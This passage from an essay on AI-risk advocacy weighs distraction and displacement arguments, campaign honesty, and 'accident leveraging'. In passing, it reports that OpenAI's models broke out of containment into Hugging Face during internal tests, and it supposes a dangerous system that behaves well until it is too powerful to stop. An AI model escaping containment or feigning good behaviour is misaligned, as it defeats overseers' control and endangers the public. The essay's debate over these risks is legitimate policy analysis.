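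Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies have found a new method, which is to flood the debate with potential future risks. Swoboda and colleagues use the tobacco industry to argue the opposite. Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell, they point out, and a company that exaggerated them would be inviting regulation. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about catastrophe would presumably have let its employees talk. (One of the paper's seven authors, Risto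 Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he isn't a neutral judge of this argument.)

Both accounts could be partly right, because a company may welcome vague talk of a distant catastrophe and still dislike specific complaints about its current models. Loi and colleagues suggest a reason. If AI stays controllable, existential risk costs the company nothing, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. This is true of the risk itself, but a law to prevent it, such as a pause or ban on superintelligence, could be very expensive for the company long before superintelligence exists. It would therefore be useful to compare the laws that companies warning about extinction have supported with those they have lobbied against.

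The distraction claim can also suit companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2023 that speculative predictions shouldn't crowd out more immediate challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction a distraction. An executive who doesn't want rules for powerful models could use that argument to oppose them. Since companies can have an interest in either side's argument, that interest isn't enough to discredit one.

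A company's motives also have little bearing on whether its warning is true. According to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, technology leaders say they are simply warning people about what is coming. They may be sincere and still gain from these warnings. Many of the scientists who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement also had nothing to sell.

People already harmed by AI have a complaint that can't be resolved by measuring attention. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* calls the focus on imagined risks a disservice to people whom AI affects today. One of them might not care whether searches for "algorithmic bias" went up. She may object that executives and well-known scientists met with heads of government in 2023, while the people their products had hurt mostly did not. Talking less about extinction wouldn't by itself get her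 a meeting. A government could invite her to its next summit and give her a way to challenge the decision that harmed her without taking extinction off the agenda.

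## The criticism that present harms crowd out superintelligence

According to the displacement claim, campaigners who lead with present harms make it more likely that politicians will never have to take a position on superintelligence. If the bereaved parents persuade Congress to pass a law on companion chatbots, for example, the senators who voted for it could tell their voters that they have dealt with AI. Many people who make this claim fear superintelligence themselves, and they think the gateway strategy could waste a rare chance to do something about it.

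### Whether a popular movement would keep the demand

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht agrees with supporters of the gateway strategy that nobody can build a mass movement on complicated arguments about loss of control. Organisers therefore have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general. Leicht thinks those worries will soon take over the movement.

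Members of a movement commit to a few specific demands and judge its success by them, so a leader who changes the demands can look like a traitor. But useful demands about superintelligence have to keep changing because the technology does. In Leicht's example, a movement for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners could justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of road deaths, but campaigners against human extinction have no such number. A politician can also satisfy people who want "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing about superintelligence.

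An early test came in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity bills. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill defines neither "safe" nor "effective" and offers no route to an international treaty. Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

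Transformer concluded that people who fear catastrophe are "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, which is what Leicht predicted. But the bill had almost no chance of becoming law, so its sponsors never had to trade one demand for another. The bill shows what two politicians like to talk about, but it is weaker evidence of what a coalition would give up in a negotiation.

### What four measures would do about superintelligence

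How much displacement matters depends on which laws a popular movement would win. Here are four that campaigners might plausibly get:

| Measure | Would it slow superintelligence down? | Would it help anyone catch a dangerous system? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Yes, for a while, unless the work moves abroad | No |
| Age limit on companion chatbots | Hardly at all | No |
| Developer liability | Perhaps, if companies fear the damages | Somewhat, because companies have more reason to look |
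| Independent audits of frontier developers | Only if someone can act on a bad result | Yes, if auditors test for loss of control early enough |

A moratorium would limit computing power, but developers also make progress by using their chips better. As a made-up example, suppose that new chips quadruple computing power each year and better algorithms make each chip three times as useful. Capability per year then grows twelvefold, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 2.8 years. If a moratorium stopped all growth in computing power, better algorithms alone would produce the same improvement in about 6.3 years.

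Three and a half extra years could be very valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control such systems. But under this bill, Congress could end the moratorium with a law that treated "safe" as meaning safe for children. Companies could also build data centres elsewhere. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a developer who withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one a hundred miles north. OpenAI has announced a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The Sanders bill tries to prevent moves abroad with export controls, which Transformer considers a stopgap.

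An age limit would keep a 14-year-old away from companion chatbots but leave the company that makes them free to train any model it liked. The company would lose some customers, but probably not enough to change its research plans.

Liability works better when the company can pay for the harm and the victims survive to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but a court can't collect more than the company has, so its expected bill is at most $10 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage. A law could narrow this gap by making companies pay heavily for near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

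Audits come closest to addressing the problem, but much depends on how they are designed. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so an auditor who examined only finished products would have been too late. Leicht makes the related point that when a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it internally, this can look like a victory for safety and still make things worse.

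People seem to turn out for the measures that do the least about superintelligence. In September 2025, over a hundred people spoke against a proposed data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, at a meeting that went on past 2 a.m. The township's planning meetings normally draw about three people. The same crowd probably wouldn't come out for an auditing standard, even though large majorities tell pollsters they want independent safety rules. Leicht similarly thinks transparency rules and whistleblower protections are too modest to rally a movement.

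### What superintelligence campaigners have to lose

Alex McCoy of Humans First calls Leicht's view "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" he finds among people who work on AI safety. He told Transformer that their concerns "will be left out" unless they take ordinary politics seriously. On this view, present harms can't crowd superintelligence out of the law, because lawmakers would never have included it unless its advocates had allies.

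A example with made-up numbers shows where he and Leicht disagree. Suppose a bill on superintelligence has a 3% chance of passing alone. A joint bill with unions and parents has a 40% chance, and the superintelligence provision has a one-in-four chance of surviving if the bill passes, so it becomes law 10% of the time. In another 30% of cases, Congress passes everything else and loses interest in AI. That is displacement, but the superintelligence bill had only a 3% chance alone, so the alliance is still the better choice. If it had a 15% chance alone, the alliance would be a mistake.

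Leicht thinks the chance alone is worth protecting. He says people who work on AI safety have two assets: expert credibility and a public that already tends to agree with them. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Leicht believes they did so partly because they thought the public opposition was genuine. He argues that the senators might have dismissed that opposition if the ban's supporters could have traced it to a few wealthy funders.

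Some evidence supports McCoy. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, so at least one ally has backed a specific bill as well as a declaration. Newsom later signed laws on frontier developers and companion chatbots within two weeks of each other, which also suggests that addressing present harms need not replace addressing catastrophic risks.

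Fortune (2026) makes a related argument about timing. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and warned about AI, there was no public backlash for his warning to build on. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, spoke to a public already angry about data centres. That anger may well have helped his warning spread. The break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier and three more years of progress in AI may also have helped.

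But allies who take up the demand can also alienate some of their own supporters. Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about AI and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some of them think talk of superintelligence is company hype and would presumably be glad to see it dropped. The alliance can also put off people who worry about extinction. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, marched in London with PauseAI and Pull the Plug in February 2026 and later complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". One reader of Transformer worried that such an alliance would lose the American right, many of whom might otherwise fear both mass unemployment and extinction.

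Leicht proposes narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, such as young people, workers or artists. He admires Encode, the youth group that signed the 2023 letter with the Future of Life Institute, for its work on AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups make no demand about superintelligence, so they can't betray one. But this approach gives up on using present harms as a gateway to concern about superintelligence, and it leaves that argument mostly to experts. Leicht still thinks governments should do something about the larger danger. According to ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he has since argued that a pause wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might.

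### Learning to fix only the visible fault

A campaign can also persuade people but teach them the wrong lesson. Suppose a company responds to the suicides by adding a filter that ends any conversation about self-harm. A mother who feared for her son reasonably stops worrying, but the filter is no evidence that the company could control a system better than its engineers at almost everything.

In a LessWrong discussion of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one commenter warned that present harms could still draw attention away from existential risk. The commenter reasoned that a halt to the most powerful AI would also limit biased software and mass unemployment, or at least give people time to deal with them. But someone who thinks bias is the real problem will look for a way to fix it, and may then be happy for companies to build any AI that isn't biased.

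Another participant in these debates, who tries to explain the danger to people in the industry, finds that even they often picture a much more competent version of today's chatbots instead of a system that could outmanoeuvre its human opponents. This person considers talk of present harms a distraction unless it leads to the problem of control, because no government would accept the drastic policies that would help, such as an international pause that included China, without a fairly accurate picture of the danger. This person would feel differently if good, politically feasible policies already existed and needed only a bigger coalition.

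That condition seems right, and it limits the objection. The more drastic a policy is, the more it matters that its supporters understand its purpose. If a legislator votes for independent audits because she distrusts technology companies, the audits will work just as well. But that distrust is unlikely to lead her to vote for a worldwide halt to superintelligence, or to defend one for ten years against countries and companies that want to resume.

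Policymakers can pay attention to AI without reaching that understanding. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by someone who works to persuade them, says that Anthropic's model Fable 5 briefly drew their attention but that they "are still worried about the wrong risks". The author admits having a stake, since the post argues for putting more money and effort into advocacy.

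Defenders of the gateway strategy reply that small dangers make larger ones easier to discuss. In 2022, one of them compared it to throwing people a few easy balls before a fast one. The same writer noted that an organisation can't easily be both the sensible group with practical proposals and the one that sounds the alarm, and suggested splitting these roles between two organisations. A campaigner could also explain how present harms relate to superintelligence, as Soares does with Adam Raine's death. The objection is strongest against campaigns that discuss only chatbot harms and leave the audience to infer the larger danger.

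The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and fears it could cause human extinction, argued in 2025 that worries about AI ethics were "poisoning the well" for existential risk in Washington. He suggested that Republicans had come to associate the word "safety" with campaigns about bias and misinformation, and stopped listening when they heard it. He said many of them were willing to discuss extinction once somebody had the chance to explain the risk.

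This is one observer's impression, though it fits the British government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Industry lobbying and AI safety's association with President Biden's executive order could also have made the word "safety" suspect. Mowshowitz's complaint also concerns particular harms. A campaigner who leads with children or jobs would meet much less hostility from Republicans than one who leads with bias, because Senator Josh Hawley and other Republicans raise those first two issues themselves. Mowshowitz also thinks most measures against everyday harms either help with existential risk or don't affect it, so he isn't asking anyone to abandon them.

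### Whether campaigners are being honest

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticises the strategy from outside. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. He deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction, but he respects their honesty. He cites a British message test, apparently Social Change Lab's, in which messages about extinction did badly and messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental harm did better, and he expects many more arguments on those themes. When he hears one, he considers whether the speaker's position is consistent or simply follows public opinion.

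His charge could cover three quite different things:

- **Choosing an emphasis.** A campaigner has several real worries and starts with the one her audience shares.
- **Hiding a motive.** She lets people think chatbots are her main concern when it is really superintelligence.
- **Stating a concern she doesn't hold.** She tells a town that a data centre will drain its water, and doesn't believe it.

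The documented campaigns mostly chose what to emphasise and said so publicly. John Sherman told a journalist that existential risk was his primary concern. Trippenbach and Scala published their own worries about catastrophe alongside their message test. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* maintains that the public's weak response to extinction does not make the risk any smaller. The Pro-Human AI Declaration prohibits superintelligence in the text that everyone signed. According to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), organisers kept the guest list of a meeting in New Orleans two months earlier secret even from the guests, but this concealed who came rather than what they wanted.

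However, a campaigner can tell a journalist her main reason for speaking and still leave most of her audience unaware of it. The father in Ohio who sees a short advertisement about his job won't necessarily look up who paid for it and what else they believe. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* has a better standard, which is to go to unions, churches and town halls and tell people there that the movement has an agenda. If the father would feel tricked on learning the campaigner's main worry, she should probably have mentioned it.

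OpenAI's funding of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition is one of the clearer cases of an undisclosed interest. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that some child safety groups left the coalition once they learned of the funding.

None of these campaigns appears to have promoted a concern that its leaders privately reject, but alliances create the temptation to do so. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned water. Understanding AI says that data centres use little water compared with factories or farms, and that some AI safety advocates think the issue is greatly exaggerated. An advocate who repeated the water argument just to please her new allies would deserve Ng's criticism. She could honestly talk about electricity instead, since customers do sometimes pay for the upgrades that data centres need. *The current AI strategic landscape* takes a similar position. It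 calls for a movement with room for conservatives, but its author refuses to pretend to be one.

A true story can also leave a false impression. Trippenbach and Scala recommend stories like Raine's even though they expect people to overestimate how common such deaths are. That goes beyond choosing what to emphasize, because they foresee the error and their campaign benefits from it. Ng thinks such errors can be very harmful. He says oil companies exaggerated the dangers of nuclear energy, which led to more air pollution and millions of early deaths. Campaigners could avoid most of the problem by saying how rare the cases are, or that nobody knows how rare they are.

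Ng also has a position to defend. In the same letter, he supports a White House plan to stop states from passing laws that limit AI development, and the campaigns he criticises are trying to pass such laws. This doesn't make his criticism of the dishonest campaigns wrong.

People who worry about existential risk had a similar argument among themselves in 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested presenting the danger of extinction without *longtermism*, the view that people should do much more to protect the interests of future generations, because anyone who doesn't want to die already has reason enough to care. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had written a book about longtermism, was nervous about any plan that promotes something other than what its supporters fundamentally believe. He pointed out that people who eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken. That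 is worse for animals, because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat.

Alexander proposed leaving out much less than a gateway campaign might. His listener still hears that AI could kill everyone, and misses only one of several reasons to care. A parent who hears only about chatbots doesn't hear about that danger at all. MacAskill's warning therefore applies more strongly to her, since her support will probably end once chatbots are no longer dangerous.

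### Whether preventing small accidents removes the warning

If a campaign against present harms leads to safety work that prevents accidents, it could also make a ban on research into extremely powerful AI systems less likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe such a ban as one of four ways humanity might survive the development of AI, and they think an accident is one of the most likely routes to it.

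Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so the public sees no disaster and companies carry on. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that people who hope for a ban should work on *accident leveraging*, making sure that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. They would also have these people blame the whole industry rather than a few bad companies. On this view, a lawsuit that persuades everyone that one chatbot maker was careless would put the blame in the wrong place.

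The arithmetic behind the idea is uncomfortable. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people and make a ban one percentage point more likely, and a ban would cut the chance of extinction by ten points. On average the accident would save

$$0.01 \times 0.10 \times 8\ \text{billion} = 8\ \text{million lives}$$

This seems to justify letting 1,000 people die based on two guesses that nobody can check. Cappelen and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They say that preventing a particular accident may barely affect the chance of a ban, and that it spares the victims in any case.

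In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a published reply, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may be unnecessary. They also doubt that such accidents would lead to a ban. Companies can describe a small accident as a technical glitch that they have fixed, while a very large one may come too late. There may be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough not to have to.

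Sterri and Skjelbred would rather make use of unemployment, which is harder to dismiss as a glitch and affects far more people. But they think only rapid job losses would unite workers, because people who lose their jobs gradually tend to blame themselves. In the short run, their strategy might therefore mean supporting faster automation and opposing job protections or a basic income. They recognise that someone who had helped speed up automation could not credibly lead workers against it, so some campaigners would have to accelerate it while others organised the workers it harmed. They leave open whether anyone could keep this arrangement from becoming publicly known and defeating itself. It would require hiding a motive on a large scale, which goes well beyond anything the existing campaigns have done.

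Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that they had never supported causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. They want to put extra resources into what happens after an accident. They concede that this could still make accidents more likely, presumably because the people doing this work could have worked on prevention instead.

They also doubted that unemployment would lead to a ban. They knew of no good example of workers' unrest leading to a permanent ban on automating a whole field, and the Luddites failed to stop the textile machines. The closest case they found was New Jersey, which still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol. American workers have little influence over Chinese policy, and a country that refused to join a ban could expect faster growth. Rapid automation might even make a ban harder, because an economy that depends on AI can't easily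 give it up.

The Hugging Face break-in weakens the worry that no warning will come. It happened despite the company's attempts to contain its models, and it left people alive and able to respond. Yet weeks later, most participants in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of it. At least for now, the public not hearing about failures probably hurts campaigners who want a ban more than safety work preventing them does.
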